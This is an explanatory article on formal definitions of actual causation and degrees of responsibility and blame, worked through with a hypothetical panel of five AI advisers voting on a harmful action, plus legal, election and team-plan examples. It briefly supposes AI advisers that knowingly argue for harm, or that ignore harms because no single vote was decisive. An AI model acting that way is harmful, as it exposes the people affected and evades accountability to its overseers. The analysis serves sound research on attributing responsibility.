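# Formal degrees of responsibility and blameworthiness in multi-agent decisions

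## The problem of sharing responsibility for an outcome nobody could have prevented alone

Formal measures of responsibility and blame assign a number, usually between 0 and 1, to each agent involved in an outcome. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several such measures since the early 2000s, many of them based on causal models, which describe mathematically what depends on what. The measures matter most when several agents push for the same harmful result and none of them could have stopped it alone. This happens often in committees, company boards and electorates, and it can also happen in groups of AI systems.

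In one example, five AI advisers each argue for or against a harmful action, and a human takes the action if at least q of them argue for it. Under q = 1 a single advocate is enough, under q = 3 the majority decides, and under q = 5 every adviser has a veto. In the main case all five argue for the action. A variant keeps the majority rule but has three advisers argue for the action and two against. The example treats the human as a fixed rule, so it leaves aside any responsibility that person bears for acting on the advice. Users of real products are freer to ignore the advice. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, has a "Model Council" mode that puts one question to GPT and Claude models at the same time, keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, but the user doesn't have to follow them.

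The everyday test of whether somebody caused a harm is whether it would have happened without them. For the panel, this means asking whether the harm would still have happened if one advocate had argued against the action instead and everyone else had acted as before.

| Rule | Advisers in favour | In favour after one advocate switches | Does the human still act? | Who made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
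| q = 1 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Nobody |
| q = 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Nobody |
| q = 5 | 5 | 4 | No | All five |
| q = 3, split panel | 3 | 2 | No | The three advocates |

Adviser 1 does the same thing in every row, so its verdict changes only because of the rule or what the others did. The two majority rows are the strangest pair. When the advisers split 3 to 2, each of the three advocates made the difference, but if the two dissenters join them, none of the five is responsible, even though more of them supported the harmful action.

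A contribution is critical if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If there are k advocates, each one's contribution is critical exactly when k = q. When k is larger than q, the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more people contributed to it than were needed. The advisers could still have stopped the action as a group. Under the majority rule, three of them would have had to switch together, and under q = 1, all five would have had to.

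American courts faced a version of this problem in the 1920s, when two separately started fires merged and burned down a property that either would have destroyed alone. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), a case about insurance for businesses interrupted by the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK Supreme Court discussed examples where the usual legal test of causation, the "but for" test, fails. In one, two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither hunter made the difference, as in the panel at q = 1. Two other examples, which the judges took from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, are closer to the majority panel. In one, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. In the other, a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have carried the decision.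 No single contribution in these two examples was necessary or sufficient. The judges thought it absurd to conclude that nobody's actions caused the destruction of the bus.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on a real case of this kind in its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990). A company's leather spray had injured customers, and in May 1981 its managers met and unanimously decided against a recall. Each could plausibly argue that the others would have outvoted him. The court accepted that this might be true but still held each manager liable, reasoning that otherwise each could escape liability by pointing to the equally wrongful inaction of the others. A manager could avoid liability only by having done everything possible and reasonable to get the recall approved.

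That is a good argument against the everyday test, but it doesn't supply a replacement or show how much each manager should answer for. For the more serious charge, the court treated the managers as joint perpetrators because they had resolved together not to act, so it could attribute everyone's omissions to each of them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the panel, because its five advisers never conferred and so made no joint resolution. For the negligence charges, the court relied on the broader idea that each manager's failure was a cause in combination with the others' failures. Making that idea precise means asking what would have happened if some of the others had also acted differently, which requires a careful way to write down hypothetical changes.

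### Writing the panel as a causal model

A causal model determines which counterfactual claims about a system are true, or how probable they are, and predicts the effects of interventions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*). Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, models a forest fire with three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either source is enough to start the fire, then FF = max(L, MD), the larger of the two values. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then FF = min(L, MD).

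Such equations, called structural equations, work in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Changing MD can change FF, but if a volcano sets the forest on fire, MD doesn't change, because nobody has dropped a match.

Background variables determine the values of L and MD. They represent everything the modeller chooses not to explain, such as the weather or the arsonist's state of mind. A particular setting of the background variables is called a context. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables, and one can find them by working through the equations in order. Halpern keeps chance out of the equations themselves, so uncertainty about whether a dropped match will start a fire becomes uncertainty about the context (how dry the wood is, say) or about which equations are right.

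An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. One then solves the equations again.

The panel needs one variable for each adviser, with Aᵢ = 1 if adviser i argues for the action and 0 if it argues against, and a variable H that is 1 if the human takes the action. Each Aᵢ simply copies a background variable Uᵢ. The rest is one equation:

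H = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅ ≥ q, and H = 0 otherwise.

The main case is the context (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the split panel is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Applying the everyday test to adviser 1 in the main case means setting A₁ to 0 and solving again. The sum falls from 5 to 4, so H stays at 1 under q = 1 and q = 3 but drops to 0 under q = 5. The forest fire is the same kind of model with two members, where "max" corresponds to q = 1 and "min" to a rule that gives each member a veto.

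Setting A₁ to 0 is different from learning that A₁ was 0. If the five advisers had similar training, learning that one of them argued against the action would be a good reason to expect that the others did too. Setting A₁ to 0 gives no such reason, because it changes only A₁ and whatever depends on A₁ in the equations.

It therefore matters which other variables depend on A₁. Suppose adviser 1 speaks first and the other four repeat whatever it says, so that A₂ = A₁, A₃ = A₁ and so on. The transcript still has five arguments in favour, and the majority rule still applies. But setting A₁ to 0 now turns all five advisers against the action, and the human does not take it, so adviser 1 made the difference. Setting A₂ to 0 still leaves four advisers in favour, so adviser 2 did not.

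Halpern acknowledges this dependence. Two closely related models can lead to different conclusions about whether one event caused another, and his definition of causation doesn't determine which model is better. He considers this an advantage because it shifts the dispute to which model better describes the world, which is what people argue about in court anyway. The choice of variables matters as much as the equations. In a model of Sam's lung cancer with no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause. This approach is reasonable, but it means that a number from any of these measures is only as reliable as the model behind it. When advisers read one another's messages, working out who was copying whom may be harder than the calculation that follows.

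### Cause, responsibility, blame and desert

"It was your fault" can mean at least four things: that your act caused the outcome, that a lot depended on your act, that you knew (or should have known) what it would lead to, or that you deserve moral criticism. People shift between these meanings in ordinary speech, and much of Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* is devoted to separating them.

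Halpern and Pearl treat causation as a yes-or-no matter. Their definition covers actual causes, the events that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, rather than general tendencies such as smoking causing cancer. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory on their account, just as each of his six supporters would be if he had won 6–5. Yet each vote mattered much less in the 11–0 win. Chockler and Halpern call this matter of degree responsibility, though they concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

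"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" reserves the word "blame" for a measure that depends on what the agent believed. If a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies from it, the death may have depended entirely on the doctor's decision. But if the doctor had no idea of the side effect, he is not to blame relative to what he actually believed. A lawyer may reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. Relative to the beliefs he ought to have had, the blame is high. Somebody has to choose which set of beliefs to use before calculating the degree of blame.

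The answers to these questions can even rank advisers in opposite orders. Suppose that under q = 5 one adviser argues for the action because somebody gave it a falsified safety report, and it had no way of knowing. The action would not have happened without its argument. Under q = 1, another adviser knows the action is harmful and argues for it alongside four others. Its argument wasn't needed, but most people would still think worse of it than of the adviser that was deceived.

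Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out moral desert. Their example is President Truman, who was unquestionably partly responsible, and to blame, in their senses of the words, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed, but their definitions include neither alternatives nor intentions. A later paper, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), compares an action with its alternatives, accounts for the burden those alternatives would have placed on the agent, and defines intention separately. It presents these as ingredients of a moral judgement.

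Papers in this literature define "responsibility" and "blame" differently. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, counts an agent as responsible only if it caused the outcome and believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting otherwise. His "responsibility" therefore includes knowledge, which Chockler and Halpern would reserve for "blame". He treats blame as stronger still, since it also requires judging how good or bad the outcome was and how much the agent would have had to give up to act differently.

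The formal measures address causation, how much the outcome depended on an act, and what the agent knew. They leave open whether an AI system can deserve criticism at all. Beckers requires that the agent had control over its action, but he takes current AI systems to meet this condition whenever the action resulted from the program running correctly, a standard that a thermostat would also meet. This stipulation is sensible for definitions meant to apply to software, but it cannot show that the software can deserve criticism.

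### What the numbers could be for

One use is in repairing a system of several agents after it fails, when an engineer wants to know what to change. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and picks out the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step, roughly the one whose reversal would have averted the failure. Any search of this kind has trouble with overdetermined failures. On the majority panel with five advocates, no single reversal would avert the failure. A method that has to name one adviser can only pick arbitrarily, and an engineer who fixes that adviser alone will see the same failure again. When the outcome is desirable, overdetermination is a strength, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using their measure to check that a system does not depend too heavily on any one component.

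*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers who should be liable when many agents cause a harm together and no single one is fully responsible. It points to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity. This helps the victim but leaves open how to divide the burden within the group. An agent's degree of responsibility also doesn't automatically determine how much it owes. Chockler and Halpern imagine two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when one rock would have been enough to break it. Each has a degree of responsibility of one half, which suggests that each owes $50. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from whichever of them can pay.

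An agent could also use degrees of responsibility to guide its choices before any harm occurs. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction, each weighing a shorter journey against the responsibility it would bear for a crash. Mu and Najib compute combinations of strategies in which neither vehicle would gain by changing its own strategy alone. They state that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

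A bad measure of responsibility can cause harm when agents use it to choose their actions. Suppose each adviser on the majority panel avoids only the harms that the everyday test would hold it responsible for, and each expects the other four to argue for the action. None of them has a reason to hold back, so all five argue for it and the human goes ahead. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reaches a similar result with three factories whose simultaneous choices decide whether the fish in three lakes survive. Under the paper's counterfactual definition of responsibility, no factory is responsible for the harm, whatever it chooses.

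## When one contribution among several counts as a cause

Under the everyday test, no argument counts as a cause on the majority panel with five advocates. One repair is to change some of the other arguments too, asking whether adviser 1's argument would have mattered if two of its colleagues had argued against the action. But these extra changes need limits. Otherwise, a rock that arrives after another rock has broken a bottle would count as a cause, since it would have broken the bottle if nobody had thrown the first one.

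### The Halpern-Pearl definition and its revisions

Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, a paper they first presented in 2001, proposed the most influential way of setting those limits. Their definition has three conditions for an event X = x to be an actual cause of an outcome in a given causal model and context:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a way to split the model's variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and a choice of hypothetical values for X and for W, such that
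  - (a) with X and W at their hypothetical values, the outcome does not happen; and
  - (b) with X back at its actual value and W still at its hypothetical values, the outcome does happen, even if one also resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the central condition. Roughly, Z contains the process that runs from the cause to the outcome, and W contains everything else. AC2(a) is the everyday test, except that it can be run in altered circumstances. AC2(b) limits those alterations. They may reveal an influence that something else was masking, but they must not interfere with the process itself. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

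When all five advisers on the majority panel argue for the action, each adviser's argument is a cause. To show this for adviser 1, we put A₁ and H in Z and the other four advisers in W, leave A₂ and A₃ at 1, and set A₄ and A₅ to 0. If A₁ is 0, the sum is 2 and the human does not act, which satisfies AC2(a). If A₁ is 1, the sum is 3 and the human acts, which satisfies AC2(b). AC1 holds because adviser 1 did argue for the action and the human did take it, and AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part. The same reasoning works for the other four advisers. On the split panel, the three advocates are causes and the two dissenters are not, because switching a dissenter could only add to the arguments in favour.

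Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in the 2005 journal version of *Causes and Explanations*. The outcome must also happen when only some of the changes to W are made and the rest of W keeps its actual values. The panel easily meets this condition, since undoing a hypothetical switch only restores another argument in favour.

Both versions still allow W to take values it never actually had, which can make people causes of a victory they voted against. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood in which one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. Only the 17 who voted for the winner are causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, the other 2 voters become causes too, although nobody has voted differently. This is because if 8 of the 17 had chosen the third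 candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of the 2 could have forced a 9–9 tie by switching to the third candidate as well.

Halpern's modified definition keeps AC1 and AC3 but allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. AC2 now requires that there be a set W of variables and a hypothetical value for X such that the outcome does not happen when X is changed to that value and W is held at its actual values. AC2(b) is no longer necessary, because the outcome happens anyway when every variable has its actual value. It now matters a great deal that X can stand for several events at once.

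On the majority panel, changing A₁ alone leaves four advisers in favour, and changing two arguments leaves three, which is still enough. Holding the other arguments at their actual values doesn't change either result, because those values are all 1. Changing three arguments leaves two advisers in favour, and the human does not act. So any three arguments together are a cause, and each argument is only what Halpern calls part of a cause. There are ten such sets, and each argument belongs to six.

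| Panel | Causes under the original definition | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1, five in favour | Each of the five arguments | All five together (1 cause) |
| q = 3, five in favour | Each of the five arguments | Any three together (10 causes) |
| q = 5, five in favour | Each of the five arguments | Each argument alone (5 causes) |
| q = 3, three in favour | Each of the three arguments in favour | Each argument in favour alone (3 causes) |

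With k advocates, a cause under the modified definition is any k − q + 1 of their arguments, just enough to bring the number in favour below q. Halpern proves that any part of such a cause is itself a cause under both earlier definitions, and he suggests that in ordinary speech people often mean these parts when they say "causes". He also sees an advantage in distinguishing causes from their parts. Under the original definition, lightning and a dropped match are each causes of a forest fire whether the fire needs both or only one. Under the modified definition, each is a cause by itself only when the fire needs both. On the panel, a fire that needs both corresponds to q = 5, and a fire that needs only one corresponds to q = 1.

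But whether something is a cause or only part of one can depend on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the forest fire started can turn each part of a cause into a cause by itself, and the same can be done for the panel. Suppose a variable N is 1 if the advisers are unanimously in favour, a variable S is 1 if exactly three or four of them are in favour, and the human acts if either is 1. This is still the majority rule. In the main case, N = 1 and S = 0. If adviser 1 switches while S is held at 0, N drops to 0 and the human does not act, so adviser 1's argument is now a cause by itself. Halpern defends such results by saying that variables of this kind belong in a model only if one cares how the outcome came about. That is plausible for a fire that burns hotter with two sources. On the panel, however, holding S at 0 means imagining a human who acts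 on five arguments but ignores four.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright based his test for causation on what was sufficient to produce the outcome, rather than on what would have prevented it. Under his NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the other conditions in the set would not have been sufficient on their own.

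A lot depends on what "sufficient" means, as Halpern argues using one of Wright's own cases. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Claire shouldn't count as a cause of the death. Yet poisoning the tea and drinking it together seem sufficient for death, and drinking it alone is not. Wright answered that the set of conditions must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the first two conditions are just as sufficient without this third one, since Pamela dies either way. He also wonders where the list would end, since one could also add that she wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

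Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses structural equations to supply the missing definition. A set of events is sufficient for Y = y if Y takes the value y however all the other variables in the model are set. An event is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if it belongs to a sufficient set of events that actually happened, and the other members are not sufficient without it. An event is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to the outcome. This definition handles the case of Pamela's tea, provided the model has a variable for whether the poison took effect while she was alive. If that variable and David's shot are both set to 0, she lives, so the poisoned tea and her drinking it are not sufficient for her death.

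*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) defines a version of NESS in causal models and gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers objects that this version misses an obvious cause. If a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead, the supervisor's shot does not count as a cause of the death, even though the victim would have lived without it.

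On the majority panel, the arguments of advisers 1, 2 and 3 guarantee the action whatever advisers 4 and 5 do, but those of advisers 2 and 3 alone do not. Adviser 1's argument is therefore a direct NESS cause, and so is everyone else's. Sets of three also appear under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but this is a coincidence. A smallest sufficient set has q members, enough to bring the action about, while a cause under the modified definition has k − q + 1 members, enough to block it by switching. When k = 5, both numbers are 3 if q = 3, but they are 1 and 5 if q = 1.

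The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use NESS as the causal part of their account of moral responsibility, alongside a condition on what the agent believed. They work with games instead of causal models. Beckers points out that their games have no steps between everyone's choices and the outcome, so they capture only direct NESS causes. Direct causes are enough for the panel, which has a single equation for H, but not for cases where the answer depends on how the outcome came about.

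Beckers's own version, counterfactual NESS (CNESS), also requires the event to have made some difference. The event must be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of variables, and it must have an alternative that would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any shorter path through the same variables. The outcome doesn't have to change. If adviser 1 had argued against the action, the human would still have acted, but adviser 1's opposition would not have been a necessary part of any set sufficient for the action. Each of the five arguments therefore passes the CNESS test.

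### Three test cases

Under all of these definitions, every advocate on the panel is at least part of a cause. The definitions give different results in other cases, three of which recur throughout the literature.

Two assassins shoot at the same moment, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a third case, a prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies.

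| Candidate cause | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either assassin's shot | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | No | No | No | No | No |
| Suzy's not throwing, when only Billy throws | No | No | No | Cause | No |
| A's loading the gun | Cause | No | No | No | No |
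| A's loading the gun, when C shoots only if B does not | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | No | No |

The everyday test gives "no" in every row. The assassins are a two-member panel with q = 1, so the results for them follow the same pattern as those for the advisers.

A model of Suzy and Billy that contains only the two throws and the bottle has the same form as the assassins' model, so nothing in it distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock, representing whether it hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

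Under the original definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because whether the bottle shatters depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. The corresponding argument for Billy's throw fails. If Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when "Billy's rock hits" is reset to its actual value of 0, but then the bottle doesn't shatter. The modified definition reaches the same result more directly. With "Billy's rock hits" held at 0, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Holding other variables fixed never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw in this way, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws.

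*Causes and Explanations* gives two replies to the objection that the extra variables simply write the desired answer into the model. First, someone who argues in court that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and another's did not has to point to a fact that would have been different if the other bullet had done so, such as the side on which the bullet entered. A model needs a variable for that fact too. Second, the paper gives another model that records only whether something hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is already broken, not whose rock it was, and Suzy's throw still comes out as the cause. On the panel, if the human stopped reading after three arguments in favour, a fourth would not be a cause, just as Billy's rock is not.

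If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, NESS counts her not throwing as a cause of the bottle shattering. Her not throwing means that her rock doesn't hit. That, together with Billy's throw, is sufficient for his rock to hit, which is sufficient for the bottle to shatter. Beckers calls this result unacceptable, which seems right, since her throw would have broken the bottle too. CNESS avoids the result because her throw would have led to the same outcome by a shorter path through the same variables, so her not throwing didn't make the kind of difference CNESS requires.

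### The gun that B never fires

Mark Hopkins and Pearl devised the loader case, which prompted the 2005 update. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause, although nobody fired that gun, because the death would depend on the loading if B shot and C didn't. The update rules this out by also requiring that the prisoner die when only one of those two changes is made. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives. Under the modified definition, C's shot is a cause by itself, and A's loading isn't one because the death doesn't depend on it, whichever actual facts are held fixed.

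Beckers then changes one detail, so that C shoots only if B does not. A's loading of B's gun still seems irrelevant. But if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Changing only A's behaviour would not have saved him, because C would still have shot. Changing only B's would not have saved him either, because B's gun was loaded. Under the modified definition, A's loading and B's not shooting are therefore a cause together, and A's loading is part of a cause. NESS and CNESS both exclude A's loading, because the only sufficient set for the death is C's shot, which doesn't require A's action.

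A defender of the modified definition could accept the verdict. Halpern does so in a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. The antidote and the assassin's restraint are jointly a cause of the drinker's survival, and Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, because the drinker would have died if both had been different. He adds that one can discount hypothetical situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Pulling the trigger of an unloaded gun at an execution might count as less normal. Still, it would be odd to tell A that he helped to cause a death by loading a gun that did not fire.

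A better reply is to treat the case like Suzy and Billy's and add the missing variable, "B's bullet hits the prisoner", which is 1 if A loads and B shoots. Its actual value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and let B shoot, C doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives. B's not shooting is now a cause by itself, so AC3 removes A from the joint cause, and A is no longer part of any cause. This gives the right answer about A, but it also makes B's not shooting a full cause of the death, even though the prisoner would also have died if B had shot.

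### Contributions that score zero

These disputes affect the measures because an agent often has to be a cause to get a positive score. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that is not a cause, so Billy gets 0, and Beckers's graded measure has a similar threshold. Chockler and Halpern's measure is based on the 2001 definition, so the man who loaded the unfired gun gets a positive score. Under the modified definition, the measure has to count parts of causes too, or all five advisers on the majority panel would score 0 and the measure would do no better than the everyday test.

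Even if parts of causes count as causes, the modified definition can leave out people who seem to be causes. Beckers cites an example from Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been fatal. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because changing his behaviour changes everyone's, while changing any of the followers' shots makes no difference if he still fires. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Under the original definition and under CNESS, each follower's shot is a cause. The panel has the same problem under q = 1 if four advisers repeat whatever the first one says.

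It is sometimes unclear which contributors should count as causes. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 80 kilograms to kill them, A's pollution was enough on its own and B's was not. Under the modified definition, B is not even part of a cause. Under the earlier versions, B's status depends on what A could have done. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B is not a cause. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because in that case the fish would have died only if B added its 60. Halpern notes that B would typically be treated as a contributor in law. He suggests accounting for this through the degree of blame, which can be above zero for B if B was unsure how much A would dump.

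## Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure how far each cause was from being critical. Their degree of responsibility therefore differs between the unanimous majority panel and the split one, although every advocate's argument is a cause in both.

### Counting the changes

Take an event X = x and an outcome, in a given causal model and context. If X = x is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

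1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest other variables whose values must change to make X = x critical. Condition AC2 of the causal definition settles which changes are allowed. Of all the hypothetical values it permits for W, the variables outside the process that leads from X to the outcome, one takes those that change the fewest variables, and k is that number. Members of W that keep their actual values don't count towards k.

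When Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0, a voter's vote becomes critical only after five of the other ten voters switch to Mr. G. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his supporters is already critical, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for Mr. G get 0, because their votes did not cause the victory. When Mr. B wins 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

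The same reasoning gives a formula for the panel. Suppose n advisers argue for the action and the human acts if at least q do. One advocate's argument is critical exactly when q advisers, including that one, are in favour. To get from n down to q, n − q of the other advocates have to switch. Switching a dissenter would only push the count further up, so there is no shorter route. Therefore k = n − q, and each advocate's degree of responsibility is

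1/(n − q + 1).

| Rule | Advocates (n) | Others who must switch (k) | Each advocate's degree | Each dissenter's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/5 | – |
| q = 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 | – |
| q = 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | – |
| q = 3, split panel | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula also applies to the elections, where a majority of eleven is q = 6 and 11 − 6 + 1 = 6, and to the forest fire. The lightning and the match each have responsibility 1/2 if either is enough to start the fire, and 1 if both are required.

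The five advocates' degrees add up to 1 under q = 1, to 5/3 under q = 3 and to 5 under q = 5, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Halpern remarks that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. A degree of 1/3 means that an argument was two changes away from being critical, not that it was responsible for a third of the harm.

The definition could use a decreasing function of k other than 1/(k + 1). Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2ᵏ may sometimes be closer to people's intuitions. Each advocate on the unanimous panel with q = 1 would then have responsibility 1/16 instead of 1/5. The ranking of any two contributions would stay the same, because both formulas depend only on k and decrease as k grows.

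### The count under the modified definition

Halpern's modified definition of causation holds W at its actual values, so the measure can no longer count changes to W, and a single event may be only part of a cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) therefore uses a version that Halpern devised for this definition. An event that is not part of any cause has degree 0. Otherwise its degree is 1/k, where k is now the smallest total, across all causes containing the event, of the variables in the cause plus the variables held fixed. There is no "+ 1" because k already includes the event itself.

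The two versions give the same result for the panel. Under the modified definition, any set of n − q + 1 arguments in favour is a cause, with nothing held fixed, so each advocate's degree of responsibility is again 1/(n − q + 1).

The versions can disagree about Suzy's degree of responsibility. In the detailed model, which has variables for which rock hits, the original version gives her a degree of 1. Her throw is critical once "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value of 0, and holding it there doesn't count as a change.

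But this means imagining that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly accurate rock misses. Chockler and Halpern suggest that one might bar such a setting as unreasonable. The easiest remaining way to make Suzy's throw critical is then to change one thing, Billy's throw, so her degree drops to 1/2. The modified count allows the setting but also counts the variables that have to stay fixed. There is one of these, plus one variable in the cause, Suzy's throw, so her degree is again 1/2.

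| Model and method of counting | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (two throws and a bottle), either count | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Detailed model, original count | 1 | 0 |
| Detailed model, original count, unreasonable settings barred | 1/2 | 0 |
| Detailed model, modified count | 1/2 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern seem to prefer 1/2, the figure they give in their introduction, and they think that barring the strange setting captures a significant intuition, presumably that a backup makes Suzy's throw matter less. The drawback is that Suzy gets the same degree whether she alone broke the bottle or her rock and Billy's hit it together, and only Billy's degree differs between the two cases.

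The modified count is also less sensitive to extra variables. Adding the variables N (all five in favour) and S (exactly three or four in favour) to the unanimous majority panel makes every argument critical when S is held at 0. Although the advisers act no differently, the original count then rises from 1/3 to 1, because it does not include variables that are held fixed. The modified count rises only to 1/2.

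### Responsibility as fault tolerance

A component with a degree of responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure. If the highest degree of any component is 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two components at once. On the unanimous majority panel, every argument has a degree of 1/3, so the harmful action would have gone ahead even if any two advisers had switched.

Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, apply the measure to model checking, which automatically tests whether a design meets a formal specification. When a design passes, engineers still want to know which parts of it mattered, because a badly written specification can be too easy to satisfy. An existing test, called coverage, asks whether changing one state of the system would make the design fail. This is the everyday test of causation, and it too misses causes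 that have backups. Suppose the specification requires that at least one of the possible next states has some property. Whether two or a hundred of them have it, none is covered. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the cases, giving each of those states 1/2 when there are two and 1/100 when there are a hundred. A degree as low as 1/100 may indicate needless redundancy or a requirement missing from the specification.

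This use helps show why Chockler and Halpern conceded that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. An adviser's degree of 1/5 under q = 1 reflects how many other advisers would have produced the same result without it.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which parts can fail separately. In the formula "(p and q) or (p and r)", with everything true, p has a degree of 1, because both halves are false without it. If separate components supply the two occurrences of p, and each can fail without the other, each has a degree of only 1/2. Chockler and colleagues consider the second model more realistic when different processes handle the two occurrences. A similar modelling choice arises with five advisers that all run on the same language model. With one variable per adviser, each argument has a degree of 1/3 under the majority rule. If the modeller adds a variable for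 a flaw in the shared language model that led all five to argue for the action, the flaw has a degree of 1.

### Who is responsible when a team plan fails

Alechina, Halpern and Logan use the modified version to work out who is responsible when a group fails to carry out a plan. A team plan consists of tasks, an agent assigned to each, and constraints on the order of the tasks. In the causal model, a task gets done if earlier tasks have made it possible and the assigned agent intends to do it. The agents' intentions depend only on background variables, and the three look for causes among those intentions.

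In their example, one contractor has to lay cables for traffic signals, and then another has to surface the road over them. If the first lays the cables and the second never turns up, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the failure.

Now suppose that the surfacing contractor also has a preparatory job to do before anyone can lay the cables, and that none of the three tasks gets done. The cable contractor never had the chance to work, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether it would have. There are two possibilities:

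- If the cable contractor was willing, the plan would have succeeded had the surfacing contractor intended to do both of its jobs. Those two missing intentions form the cause. The cable contractor's degree is 0.
- If the cable contractor was unwilling too, all three intentions would have had to be different. The cause has three parts, and the cable contractor's degree is 1/3.

Because one agent may have several tasks, Alechina and colleagues define an agent's degree as the largest value of m/k, where m is the number of variables in the cause that the agent controls. The surfacing contractor's degree is therefore 2/2 = 1 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. This result is questionable, since the contractor neglected the same two jobs in both cases and its degree falls only because somebody else would also have failed the team if given the opportunity.

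The panel formula also gives a degree of 1/3. A plan that needs every task fails if even one agent is unwilling to do its part, so its failure is like a panel decision with q = 1. The three missing intentions correspond to three advocates, which gives 1/(3 − 1 + 1) = 1/3.

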